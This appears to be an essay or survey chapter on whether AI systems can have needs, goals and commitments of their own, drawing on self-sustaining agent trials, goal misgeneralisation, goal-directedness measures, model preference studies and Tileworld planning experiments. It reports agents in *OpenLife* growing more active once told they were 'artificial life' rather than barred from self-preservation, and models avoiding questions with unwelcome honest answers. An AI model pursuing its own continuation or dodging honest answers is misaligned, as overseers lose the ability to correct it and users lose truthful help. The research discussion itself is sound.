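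The longest trial with a detailed record is *OpenLife*, which ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks up to mid-June 2026. Every model call drew on a budget, and the agents began with a fixed balance of $600. None earned enough to keep going, and from 9 May the researchers kept them running with an allowance of $15 a day. On day 85 a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays that one agent, sami, had written and put on sale.

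Earlier, the same agent had spent most of its daily budget just waking every five minutes and going back to sleep. The researchers lengthened the interval, and later let agents set it themselves. This gave the agents a way to take the cost of their own computation into account, though *OpenLife* reports no test of how well they did so. The researchers also noticed that a model that could competently solve problems it was given was much worse at finding problems whose solutions would help it survive.

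*OpenLife* also shows how much the agents' behaviour depends on the prompt. The agents ran on software with a prompt stating that they had no independent goals and should not pursue self-preservation. In late April the researchers replaced this with a description of the agents as "artificial life, living in the real world". Unprompted activity rose steeply afterwards, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the agents' own tendencies from that of the new description.

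Without such a description, agents seem to take little interest in resources. Cesarano, Andersson and colleagues, in *AI Agents Decline Free Beer but Have a Big Heart*, offered eleven agents a card with $5 on it to spend however they liked. Seven refused, one stalled and three gave the money to charity. The study was light-hearted and ran one trial per set-up, but no agent used the money to buy itself more computing time, which none of them needed because somebody else was paying for it.

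Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, set out what it would take for an agent to support itself. Over some period, it must expect to earn at least what it uses:

```
expected revenue  ≥  model calls + tools + servers
                     + transaction fees + failed attempts
```

The main barrier they identify is reliable earning. They cite a 2025 benchmark of freelance projects on which leading agents succeeded about 2.5 per cent of the time. Agents have improved a great deal since then and their running costs have fallen, so this figure is a poor guide to how reliably they can support themselves at the end of 2026. They also point out that small mistakes build up over long tasks, that an agent may break its own software when it changes it, and that researchers lack good tests that measure profit as well as success. Some agents get money without doing useful work. According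 to *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), those in a project called Spore.fun fund themselves by launching cryptocurrency tokens. Qu and colleagues consider such agents fragile because most rely on a single source of income.

An agent that earned enough to cover its costs would still depend on its host. If the hosting company shut down the computer, the agent would stop, however much money it had.

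Every system that has been running spends energy on computation, so the table covers only the two more demanding senses of bearing its cost:

| System | Counts the cost of its own computing? | Depends on its own activity to meet that cost? |
|---|---|---|
| Robot with a work and refuelling cycle | No, only the charge left | Yes, if someone provides a charger |
| EcoBot-III | No | Yes, if someone provides food |
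| Simulated homeostatic learner | No | No |
| Man and Damasio's soft robot | Not part of the proposal | Possibly, if it were built |
| Masumori and Ikegami's creatures | No, only moves and messages | No |
| Zhang and Shang's agents | Possibly, but not tested | Yes, by the rules of the simulation |
| Conway Research's Automaton | Yes, by a built-in rule | By design, but with no results |
| PetriLabs | Planned | Planned, with no results |
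| Agents on build or die | By design | By design, but earnings were tiny |
| *OpenLife* | To some extent | Attempted, then replaced by an allowance |

### Can an added need be the system's own?

Conway Research describes the rule that an agent without money must stop as "not a punishment" but "physics". This is half true. Chips do need electricity, but the agent stops because of software that checks its balance. If someone deleted the check and kept paying the bill, the agent would run as before. The need to pay is explicitly artificial in *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026), which adds a "metabolic" charge to an agent on a blockchain whose bills a patron used to pay. The system deducts this charge in every cycle without the agent's authorisation.

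Such a dependence need not belong to the machine's designer, because a need can come from somebody else's decision and still be one's own. Poultry breeders have selected chickens for fast growth, which has also increased the birds' appetites. A modern broiler is hungrier than its ancestors for commercial reasons, but the hunger is the chicken's, not the breeder's, just as the hunger that evolution gave other animals is their own.

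The more important difference is how hunger relates to the need for food. Someone who has lost their appetite through illness can still starve, but evolution keeps hunger roughly in line with need, because animals whose hunger is a poor guide to their needs tend to leave fewer descendants. EcoBot-II needed food but had nothing like hunger, since running low on flies did not make it look for more. A simulated homeostatic learner has something like hunger but needs nothing. Automaton has a version of both, because a low balance changes what it does and an empty one stops it. But its designers wrote the two rules separately. If they set the threshold for saving money far too low, the agent would keep running out, and nothing in the design described so far would correct the mistake.

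Selection among agents could correct it. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) starts with twenty agents whose prompts are slight variations of one original, and has them compete to answer arithmetic problems. One version of the market favours accuracy and the other low token use. The agents developed undesirable traits that neither market directly rewarded. If an agent came to use fewer tokens through this process, it would be because more wasteful agents had failed, much as animals feel hunger because they descend from ancestors that ate enough. The researchers still wrote the market's rules, but their role resembles that of breeders who choose which chickens to keep.

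So a dependence can be a system's own even if a designer added it. But things can go badly for the chicken, and this may not be true of Automaton. On the self-maintenance view, this is partly because the chicken turns its feed into its own body. An agent's money goes to a company whose staff replace the chips, and none of it becomes part of the agent. On the rival view, frustrated desires are enough for things to go badly, so it would matter whether the agent wants to keep running. The evidence from *OpenLife* is awkward here, because its agents became much more active only after the researchers had removed the agents' instruction not to preserve themselves. Qu and colleagues assume that the developer sets an agent's top-level goal, which might be long-term survival. On that assumption, the agent is given the goal of staying in business in the same way as it is given a task like booking a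 flight.

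## Where a machine's goals come from

A goal that a developer gives a program, such as staying in business, doesn't seem to be the program's own. But people's goals also come partly from outside them. A doctor's daughter may want to be a doctor because she grew up admiring her mother, and few people would say the ambition is her mother's. An account of what makes a goal a system's own has to explain why her case differs from the program's, or show that it doesn't.

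### What a system is built for and what it pursues

A system's design objective is what its makers built or trained it to do well at. The goal it pursues can be different. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but many people who want sex and company use contraception. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated a similar difference in a program they had trained to reach a coin in a video game. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the program often ran past it to the end. It had learned to pursue something more like getting to the right than getting the coin. A system can also, like a mousetrap, do well at its design objective without pursuing any goal.

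Machines already have plenty of freedom over subgoals, which a system pursues only as a means to something else. *Machine Intentions* (Berkich, 2018) gives the example of the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity. Mission control chose the destination, but the rovers mapped the ground and compared routes for obstacles and slopes. The dispute is about final goals, which a system pursues for their own sake. The coin program shows that training can produce a final goal that nobody chose. That alone doesn't make the goal the program's own, just as a bent gear doesn't give a clock its own standard for keeping time.

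### Are all of a machine's goals imposed?

Some philosophers think that agency can be derived in the same way as intentionality, so that whatever a robot does is an extension of what its designer does. Their reasoning is roughly this:

1. Designers fix a machine's purpose when they specify what it is to do.
2. Any goal the machine forms later serves that purpose.
3. A goal that a system has only because of somebody else's purpose belongs to that other person.
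4. So a machine's goals belong to its designers.

Berkich discusses a related argument that the American philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker published in 1981. Baker held that an agent must be able to form intentions, and that forming one means thinking "I shall do this". She argued that nobody can program such a first-person thought, because programs only transform third-person information by rules. Berkich replies that even people rarely meet this standard. A caveman escaping a tiger, for example, would lose time if he stopped to think "I shall climb this tree". Baker later allowed that a dog digging up a bone reasons from its own point of view without having a concept of itself.

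Berkich also thinks Baker's picture of programming is too narrow. It fits a wind-up toy car that follows a route someone has notched into a plastic disk. But a machine with sensors can in effect notch its own disk, and some programs evolve by mutation or write further programs. These replies show that a programmer need not know or decide what a machine will do, but not that the machine has a final goal of its own. In Berkich's example of learning, the car adjusts its disk according to whether it is getting closer to a navigation goal that somebody gave it.

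The third step is more vulnerable, because it assumes that a goal belongs to whoever was responsible for it. A broiler chicken's hunger is the chicken's even though breeders increased it, and a similar point applies to goals. In fact, if owning a final goal required having chosen it, people would have no final goals of their own:

1. To choose a final goal, and not just find oneself with it, one needs a standard for comparing the candidates.
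2. Either one chose this standard or one didn't.
3. If one didn't, the choice rests on something that genes, upbringing or luck supplied.
4. If one did, one needed a further standard to choose it by, and the same question arises again.
5. Nobody has made infinitely many choices, so every choice of a final goal rests on a standard that the chooser didn't choose.

The philosopher Galen Strawson used a similar regress to argue that nobody is ultimately responsible for what they do. A coin toss would stop the regress, but picking a career at random would not make it more your own than choosing medicine simply because you loved it.

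One can conclude either that nobody has goals of their own or that a goal can be someone's own without their having chosen it. Most people find the second much more plausible, because if nobody has goals of their own, a woman's lifelong wish to be a doctor is no more hers than a wish that a hypnotist planted in her last night. The hypnotist overrode motives she already had. If her parents had selected an embryo with genes for a love of music, the love would still be hers, because she had no earlier motives for it to displace.

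Machines get goals in more than one way. Training a network from random weights is more like selecting an embryo, since the network had no motives before, while prompting a trained model is more like instructing someone who already has a character. On this view, a disposition that a language model acquired in training is a better candidate for its own goal than a task a user has just typed, although people are responsible for both. Further training that overwrites settled dispositions is harder to classify.

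### Endorsing a goal and adopting one

Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1971 that a desire that moves a person is their own if they want to have it, whatever its source. For example, two addicts may crave the same drug, but one wishes he were free of the craving and the other is happy to have it. On Frankfurt's account, the craving moves the first addict against his will, while the second has made it his own.

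Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a higher-order desire is just another desire. If the addict's wish to be free needs no endorsement, it is unclear why the craving needed any, and if it does, the regress returns. Frankfurt first answered that a person can commit himself decisively to a desire, and later that he need only be satisfied with it, meaning he has no inclination to change. This stops the regress but also makes endorsement easier to achieve. Training could make a language model helpful and also teach it to approve of being helpful. Parents can likewise teach a child both to be polite and to value politeness, though she may later reject both.

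Requiring every agent to endorse its goals is too strict. Frankfurt thought that animals and very young children have no views about which desires should move them. But a cat stalking a bird still wants the bird, and no one else has a better claim to that goal.

In 1995, the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi suggested a test that doesn't require higher-order desires. An autonomous agent adopts someone else's goal only if it believes that doing so will serve goals it already has. If a neighbour asks you to water her plants, you may agree because you like her or because you will need a favour later. She can give you the goal only by changing what you believe, and you have some control over that too. A delivery robot that drives to any address someone enters fails this test. A language model that helps with an apology but refuses to help with a threat does filter requests, but this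 doesn't show that it accepts requests because they serve a goal it already had.

Michael Luck and Mark d'Inverno put a similar idea into a formal hierarchy, also in 1995. They define an agent as an object with goals, which may be somebody else's, so a cup is an agent while a person uses it to hold coffee. An autonomous agent must also have motivations, which are standing desires or preferences that generate goals. Luck and d'Inverno treat these motivations as basic, so they end the regress by stipulation. Both proposals explain well how a system that already has motives can make a borrowed goal its own, but neither explains how a system gets its first motives.

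### Goals that come from learning

A machine's first motives might come from learning. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) starts from Dretske's view that a system acts when learning has put a state in control of its behaviour because of what that state indicates. Butlin thinks this view counts too many systems as acting. AlexNet, a program that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, learned by guessing a label, receiving the correct one and adjusting its weights. Some pattern inside it came to produce the label "panda" because that pattern tends to occur when the picture shows a panda, which is all Dretske's theory requires. But AlexNet isn't pursuing a goal, and its answer to one picture during training doesn't affect which picture comes next.

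Butlin contrasts AlexNet with DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games from the score. A move that earns nothing at once may make a later gain possible, so the program has to pass credit back to earlier moves. Suppose that opening a door scores nothing and taking the treasure behind it scores 10. All estimates start at zero, future points count for 90 per cent, and each correction closes the whole gap:

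```
correction = points now + 0.9 × value of best next move − old estimate

first game, taking the treasure:   10 + 0.9 × 0  − 0  =  10
second game, opening the door:      0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0  =   9
```

The program now assigns a value of 9 to opening the door, although opening it has never scored a point. For Butlin, this is how having a goal begins. An agent is a system that produces some of its outputs because it has learned, through repeated interaction with its surroundings, what they lead to. A heart has a function too, but we can explain what it does without giving it a goal.

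Butlin's account makes agency depend on a system's history, so DQN remains an agent after its training stops. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, generally deny that a fixed policy is an agent. Butlin's account also implies that a second network, trained to copy DQN's moves one at a time, would play as well as DQN but would not be an agent. This conclusion is as hard to believe as the similar one about Swampman, but Butlin accepts both.

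A language model that has only learned to predict text has no goals on Butlin's account, because its predictions during training don't affect the text it receives next. Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks, where running a command changes what the model receives next, so these models could have goals in Butlin's sense.

However, learning doesn't always settle which goal a system has. In the coin game, going right and getting the coin earned the same reward throughout training, so the history of rewards fits both goals. The program's behaviour after Langosco and colleagues moved the coin is better evidence of which goal it had. Butlin's account also leaves the choice of reward to the designer. It explains how a machine can have a goal at all, but the goal condition requires more than that.

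### Goals that come from a system's own dynamics

Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, set a more demanding standard. In an agent, they think, the system itself compresses a mass of small-scale detail into a few variables, and those variables then constrain the detail. *E. coli*, for example, responds to a rise in temperature by turning down its genes for respiration before oxygen runs low. The temperature stands in for a change that the bacterium hasn't met yet, and so lets it prepare. Horibe and Suzuki compare several systems:

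| System | Compresses its own detail? | Do the results constrain it? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling stone | No | No | No |
| Steam-engine governor | No | Yes | No |
| Network that compresses images | Yes | No | No |
| Language model | Yes | Yes | No, because designers supplied the objective |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes, minimally |
| Human | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The language model fails only because of where its organisation came from. Its developers adjusted it to meet an external target, such as predicting text or earning high human ratings, whereas the bacterium's organisation maintains the bacterium itself. Horibe and Suzuki are just as strict about learners that seek novelty or keep an internal variable near a set point. They regard the quantity such a learner maximises as an observer's description of the system, not something the system generates.

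Horibe and Suzuki's main evidence that a bacterium generates its own constraints is that it can reorganise. When experimenters reversed the usual link between warmth and lack of oxygen, *E. coli* evolved a weaker response. But this happened through selection over generations, and a language model also reorganises if engineers retrain it on different data. Horibe and Suzuki can answer that selection kept whatever helped the bacteria survive, while retraining keeps whatever satisfies the engineers. This answer depends on self-maintenance being the only source of goals, which is difficult to show. Children have goals of their own even though their parents' approval shapes them to fit other people's standards, so an outside evaluator doesn't by itself prevent a system from having its own goals.

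Haidemariam (2026), in *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning*, takes the opposite view of current systems. He argues that older AI followed external instructions, while agentic AI "forms, maintains, and revises goals" by repeatedly planning, acting and evaluating the results. The paper is theoretical, and the programs it cites, such as AutoGPT, don't clearly show that agentic AI forms or revises its final goals. AutoGPT breaks its user's objective into tasks, so when it replaces one task with another, it is revising a subgoal.

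### Learners that set their own goals

Some learning programs do choose what to work on without a user's request. A common design repeats four steps:

1. The system picks a goal from a range of possible ones, such as moving a cube to a certain spot.
2. It tries to reach the goal and records whether it succeeded.
3. It compares its recent success rate on goals of that kind with its earlier rate. The difference is its learning progress.
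4. It picks another goal, favouring the kinds on which it is making the most progress.

In 2019, Cédric Colas and colleagues used this method in CURIOUS, a system that controls a simulated robot arm. Suppose the arm's success rate has risen from 95 to 96 per cent for reaching for a point and from 20 to 45 per cent for pushing a cube, but has stayed at zero for moving a cube beyond its reach. If CURIOUS picks goals in proportion to these changes of 1, 25 and 0 points, it will practise pushing 25 times out of 26. It will neglect both the skill it has mastered and the one it can't learn. CURIOUS ignores whether a change is up or down, so it also returns to a skill it is losing. It sometimes picks at random in case another skill has become learnable.

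In 2023 Guanzhi Wang and colleagues tested Voyager, an agent that set its own goals from a much wider range. It used the language model GPT-4 to play Minecraft, a game in which players explore, gather materials and make things. At each stage GPT-4 proposed a task suited to the agent's items and skills, wrote code to carry it out and checked the result. Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, about 3.3 times as many as the other agents the researchers tested. When they replaced GPT-4's tasks with a random series, Voyager found 93 per cent fewer items.

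So Voyager's success depended mostly on choosing the right task at the right time, and no human made those choices. But its prompt included an ultimate goal, to discover as many diverse things as possible, and the tasks it set itself served that goal. In CURIOUS, the designers fixed the range of possible goals, the tests for success and the preference for learning progress. Neither system could stop learning and pursue something else instead.

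A fixed preference for progress doesn't disqualify a system under the regress argument, since evolution presumably gave children their curiosity. But a child also feels hunger, fear and affection, and she may give up a puzzle because a friend has arrived. CURIOUS has no other motive that could override its preference for progress, so its choice of goals is more like a chess program's choice of moves than a child's choice of how to spend an afternoon.

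### Measuring how far a system pursues a goal

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea of explaining behaviour by its goals into a score. They ask how much better one can predict a system's choices by supposing that it pursues a given goal, with whatever level of competence fits best, than by supposing that it chooses at random. Suppose that a mouse can go left or right, knows where the cheese is and heads for it 80 per cent of the time:

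```
prediction using the goal:   0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2  =  −0.50
prediction at random:        ln 0.5                   =  −0.69
goal-directedness:           −0.50 − (−0.69)          =   0.19
```

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that wanders at random scores 0. A system always scores 0 for a goal that it can't affect. The score is the same whether the mouse pursues the goal or flees it, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. Where the goal came from doesn't affect the score either. A mouse that wants cheese and a toy mouse programmed to find it get the same score if they move in the same way. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) suggested a measure that is easier to compute, based on whether a policy looks nearly optimal for many simple reward functions. This measure also depends only on what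 the system does.

A skilled but half-hearted system may outperform a clumsy one that is trying its best. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compared each model with what it could have achieved:

```
goal-directedness  =  (actual result − random result)
                      / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)
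```

Everitt and colleagues measured goal-directedness by how much of its ability a model uses on a task. They estimated that ability by testing each part of the task separately. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using measurements that were slightly wrong each time. If choosing blocks at random gives a 14 cm tower and a model's full ability would give 18 cm, a model that builds a 17 cm tower scores 0.75, because it gains three of the four possible centimetres. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse.

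The models tested date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. The method would apply to any model, but Everitt and colleagues point out that it measures only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. A model trained to keep its answers short might measure each block only once because brevity competes with the task. A low score could therefore mean that the model has a goal of its own or that it has hardly any goal.

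Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, found what may be a trace of such a competing goal. They had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigate small mazes to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and opened the door every time. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, now useless. The model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were toward the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from its training data that keys in games mean progress.

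The model's tendency to collect keys seems more like a habit than a final goal, although it came from the model in the sense that nobody asked for it. A man on holiday might likewise set off toward his office at nine out of habit, without having decided that he wants to work. The model would give better evidence of a goal if it overcame obstacles to get useless keys, for example by finding a new route when a wall blocked the first one.

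Arghal and colleagues also trained a second network to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. It identified about three-quarters of the squares correctly from activity before the model began to reason. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the reconstructed one. Many mistakes may therefore have come from an inaccurate internal representation of the maze rather than weak pursuit of the goal. But altering the internal activity changed the model's choices only under certain conditions, so the researchers haven't established that the model uses this representation to choose its moves.

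### Preferences that nobody specified

One way to look for goals that don't come from a prompt is to let a model choose between tasks. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave twenty language models pairs of tasks and had them start on the one they picked. In one experiment, models chose between doing a task a certain number of times and doing it twice as many times. Some tasks were tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. When tedious and creative tasks required answers of the same length, models tended to choose fewer repetitions more often for the tedious ones. More capable models showed a stronger aversion to tedium.

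In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from Quora. Wang and colleagues wrote the rest so that good answers would resemble what models write when they can write about anything, which is mostly contemplative essays on subjects like memory and silence. Nearly every model favored these questions. Models also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome.

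Wang and colleagues argue that many of these preferences are "emergent", because developers have no reason to want a model that dislikes tedious work. The preferences could still come from training, since people complain about boring tasks in much of the text that models learn from. Wang and colleagues couldn't test where the preferences arose because they had no access to models from before the later stages of training. Models might also choose shorter lists to sort to avoid mistakes, since a sorted list can be wrong in a way that a metaphor can't. However, more capable models avoided tedium more, even though they presumably make fewer mistakes.

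To count as a goal, a preference should be fairly stable and affect what the system does elsewhere. The evidence on stability is mixed. Wang and colleagues found that more capable models were less likely to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. But six of the twenty models favoured either the first or the second question so strongly that they would pick it about three-quarters of the time or more when the two were equally attractive. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) likewise found that models' economic choices changed with how the researchers presented the options.

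There is less evidence that these preferences act as motives. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) measured how a model ranks outcomes, then tested whether it performed better on a writing task when success would bring about an outcome it ranked highly. According to Wang and colleagues, the study found no reliable effect. This is close to a test of Castelfranchi's condition, since an agent that adopts tasks because they serve its existing goals should care what success will bring. However, the models may already have been performing as well as they could, or they may not have treated the promised outcome as real. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to questions to predict how they would play the last round of several games, when there are no later rounds to plan for. The predictions were most consistently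 wrong about how much the model would earn for itself.

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that a preference can be a real state inside a model. In two models, a pattern of internal activity tracked which tasks the model would choose, even as different prompts changed its preferences. In one of them, strengthening or weakening this pattern changed the choices, so in that model, at least, the preference is more than an observer's summary of behaviour.

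When Gilg and colleagues prompted a model to play an evil character, its preferences tended to be the opposite of the usual assistant's, but the pattern they found in the assistant still predicted and steered its choices. The model seems to use some of the same machinery to form preferences in both roles, while the role determines much of what it prefers. An actor playing Iago has his own reasons for taking the part and for leaving it afterwards. To find something comparable in a language model, researchers would need to look for preferences that stay the same across characters and affect which characters the model will play.

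## How an agent limits its own processing

A system with several goals can't think about all of them at once. A woman who wants to become a doctor, visit her brother and eat lunch will do none of these if she spends the day asking which matters most. The goal condition requires an agent to limit for itself which goals its processing serves. The American philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of intention explains why anyone with limited time needs such a limit.

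### Why plans save thinking

Bratman argued in 1987 that an intention is more than a strong desire. You can want to spend Friday evening both at a concert and at home, but you can't sensibly intend to do both. Once you intend to go to the concert, you need to work out how to get there, you can ignore other invitations for that evening, and you can plan the rest of the week assuming you will be out.

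An agent with unlimited computing power wouldn't need intentions, because it could work out the best action at every moment. Real agents take time to deliberate, and the world may change before they finish. A plan saves some of that time by determining in advance which computations the agent can skip, but only if the agent doesn't keep reconsidering it.

Plans should also leave some details undecided. Someone who decides to buy a book can decide later how to pay for it. If she then spends all her cash at lunch, she can still carry out her plan, which she couldn't do if it required paying in cash.

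### A filter and an override

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned this theory into a design for an artificial agent, which works as follows:

1. The agent looks for ways to carry out the plans it already has. This is means-end reasoning. A separate component proposes further options when the agent notices a change in its surroundings.
2. A filter compares each option with the existing plans and passes the compatible ones on to deliberation.
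3. Meanwhile, an override checks whether any option meets one of a set of conditions for reopening a plan. If an incompatible option meets one, it goes to deliberation too, along with the part of the plan it conflicts with. The agent ignores all other incompatible options.
4. Deliberation weighs the options that remain, and the agent adds the result to its plans as a new intention.

Bratman and colleagues imagine a robot called Rosie that repairs computer equipment. A terminal has a faulty display, so Rosie decides to replace the picture tube and brings a new one. When it arrives, it discovers that someone has turned the contrast off. Turning the contrast up is incompatible with the plan to replace the tube, so the filter blocks this option. But turning it up is far cheaper than replacing the tube, which triggers the override. Rosie deliberates, drops the plan and turns up the contrast.

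Reconsidering was clearly worthwhile here, but in other versions of the story it is not:

| What Rosie finds | Does it reconsider? | What it does | Was that the right policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast turned off | Yes | Turns it up | Yes |
| Old tube can be repaired, which is slightly better | Yes | Repairs it | No, deciding took more time than it was worth |
| Old tube can be repaired but will soon fail again | Yes | Replaces it as planned | No, deciding changed nothing |
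| A spare tube, worse than the one it brought | No | Uses its own | Yes |
| A spare tube, slightly better and easy to compare | No | Uses its own | No |
| A spare tube, slightly better but slow to compare | No | Uses its own | Yes |

In the last case Rosie installs the worse tube, though it would have chosen the better one if it had stopped to think. Bratman and colleagues don't count this as a fault, because thinking would have kept Rosie from more important work.

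No override can get every case right. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, points out that the override has to take less computation than deliberation, or the agent might as well deliberate about everything. Cariani also points out that if the override could perfectly predict what deliberation would decide, the agent would have no need to deliberate. He proposes that an agent should reconsider when an incompatible option is much better in some respect that the agent can check with almost no computation. Rosie, for example, could check whether turning a knob is cheaper than a new tube.

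### Belief-desire-intention programs

Computer scientists call a program a belief-desire-intention program if it stores these three things separately and uses them to decide what to do. *Planning Agents* names PRS, which Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky described in 1987, as the first. Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) divide the work of such a program into deliberation, which produces intentions, and means-end reasoning, which produces plans for achieving them. A simple version runs in a loop:

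```
repeat:
    update beliefs from what the sensors detect
    if there is reason to reconsider:
        deliberate and update intentions
    if there is no workable plan for the current intention:
        find one
    carry out the next step of the plan
```

A programmer can label any data "intention", so the label is no evidence that the program intends anything. How the program uses the data is better evidence. On Bratman's theory, an intention should give the agent further problems to solve, keep conflicting options out of deliberation and resist reconsideration. Cariani notes that some philosophers think intentions are only combinations of beliefs and desires. Even if those philosophers are right, a designer has reason to treat intentions separately, because intentions do a different job from other desires.

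### When commitment pays

To study this experimentally, Pollack and Ringuette (1990), in *Introducing the Tileworld*, built a simulated robot and a world that changes unpredictably around it. The robot earns points by pushing tiles into holes on a grid, and new holes appear while it works. Cariani gives the rules they used. For a hole that needs one tile, these are:

```
override:      reopen the plan if
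               new hole's points − current hole's points > v

deliberation:  value = points / (steps from robot to hole
                                 + 2 × steps from hole to tile)
```

Suppose v is 20 and the robot is working on the first hole below when one of the others appears:

| Hole | Points | Steps from robot | Steps from hole to tile | Value | Override? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 40 | 4 | 3 | 4.0 | – |
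| Distant | 70 | 10 | 10 | 2.3 | Yes |
| Nearby | 50 | 2 | 1 | 12.5 | No |

The robot stops to deliberate about the distant hole, then keeps its plan. It ignores the nearby hole, which is three times as good as the current one. If v were below 10, the robot would consider the nearby hole, but it would also waste time on many more holes like the distant one.

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simpler Tileworld and a simpler rule based on time. Cautious agents reconsidered at every tick, bold agents (Cariani would rather call them "stubborn") only after finishing what they were doing, and others at fixed intervals in between. According to Cariani, bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they wasted no time reconsidering. Cautious agents did best when it changed very fast.

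Martha Pollack later ran a larger experiment, which Pollack, in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, describes. In this version the robot also had to refuel, and it earned extra points for tiles that matched a hole's shape, so it had more to deliberate about. She compared 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of 80,000 ticks for each combination. The most committed agent scored higher on average than the least committed one at every rate. The t values below measure the gap between them relative to the variation in their scores, and a value above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance:

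| Rate of change | t |
|---|---|
| 1 (slowest) | 1.1 |
| 5 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 5.7 |
| 20 | 7.0 |
| 40 | 3.2 |
| 60 (fastest) | 0.7 |

In the slowest world, agents usually had enough time to reconsider without losing much. As changes became more frequent, agents had more options to ignore and less time, so commitment helped more. At still higher rates, missed opportunities did more damage, and in the fastest world both agents failed at nearly everything.

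The two experiments gave conflicting results for fast worlds. One possible reason is that Kinny and Georgeff's bold agents ignored everything until they had finished, whereas a filter with an override can still let important options through. Another is that deliberation took more work in the richer world. If Kinny and Georgeff's result holds in some environments, an agent that moves between slow and fast ones would do better by adjusting how committed it is.

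### A limit or a setting?

In all these experiments, the researchers chose how committed each agent would be. The number v limits what the robot thinks about, but this limit doesn't seem to be the robot's own, just as a setting of eighteen degrees isn't the thermostat's own.

Bratman and colleagues suggest in a footnote that an agent might eventually adjust its own override. It would raise the threshold if it noticed that it was deliberating too often without result, and lower it if it was missing too many opportunities. A Tileworld robot that had reconsidered twenty times and changed its plan only once might raise its threshold v from 20 to 30. Its limit would then depend on its own experience, though a designer would still have written the rule for adjusting v.

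People don't choose most of their limits either. Cariani quotes Bratman's view that reconsidering a plan, or failing to, often comes from habit, and is rational if the habit is a reasonable one to have. A man who struggles to order from any menu didn't choose to be indecisive, but the indecision is still his own. So a limit, like a goal, can be a system's own even if the system didn't create it. It seems more reasonable to require that the limit serve the system's own goals and that the system be able to change the limit when it serves them badly. The self-adjusting robot meets the second requirement, but whether it meets the first depends on where its goals came from.

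### Commitment under pressure

Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, proposes a way to test whether a system is committed to a goal without looking inside it. An experimenter names a goal and then changes the system's constraints, for example by giving it less time, more memory or misleading information. If the system changes its strategy so that it still does as well as its new constraints allow, this is evidence of commitment. A student who normally needs an hour for a test but does equally well in 45 minutes has adapted in this way. Doing equally well on coloured paper isn't evidence of commitment, because the colour doesn't make the test harder.

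A commitment's strength depends on which constraints make the system fail:

```
A is more committed than B if
    every constraint that makes A fail also makes B fail, and
    at least one other constraint makes B fail too
```

Suppose Anna eats meat only when she is starving, and Ben eats it when he is starving or when refusing would offend his host. Anna is the more committed vegan because Ben makes the same exception she does and one more. Comparing exceptions this way can't rank everyone. If Carla gives in only when a restaurant has nothing else and Dev gives in only to avoid awkwardness, neither is more committed than the other.

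A system may show its commitment to a goal by keeping to it even when dropping it would be a better use of its resources. Fleig-Goldstein's test includes such cases, but it measures performance only against the named goal. A vegan who starves rather than eat meat does very badly if the goal is staying alive, but perfectly if the goal is avoiding meat. Persistence alone doesn't show commitment to a goal, however. A Tileworld robot that keeps heading for a hole it can no longer fill is not showing a strong commitment to scoring points, because a committed robot would look for another hole.

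The test can also distinguish a weak commitment from one with an exception. Suppose two castaways both eat meat to survive. One thinks this is wrong and would refuse the meat if she had more willpower. The other thinks survival justifies eating it, so more willpower would make no difference.

The experimenter names the goal, so no one has to guess the system's goal, but passing the test doesn't make that goal the system's own. A chess program passes to some extent for the goal of winning if it searches less deeply when its clock is running down and makes good use of extra memory. Fleig-Goldstein would accept that it has a limited commitment to winning. But the program can't give up that commitment, and its programmers chose both the goal and how it adapts when time is short.

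### Can an optimiser respond to norms?

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that language models trained on human feedback cannot have commitments at all, however good they become. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. To respond to norms, a system must treat some boundaries as absolute, so that no gain elsewhere can make up for crossing them.
2. It must also be able to stop when it is about to cross one, even if continuing has the highest expected value.
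3. Training on human feedback combines accuracy, politeness and everything else into a single score, so any value can be traded for another.
4. A system trained this way produces every output by maximising that score.
5. So it has no absolute boundaries and cannot stop for the sake of one.
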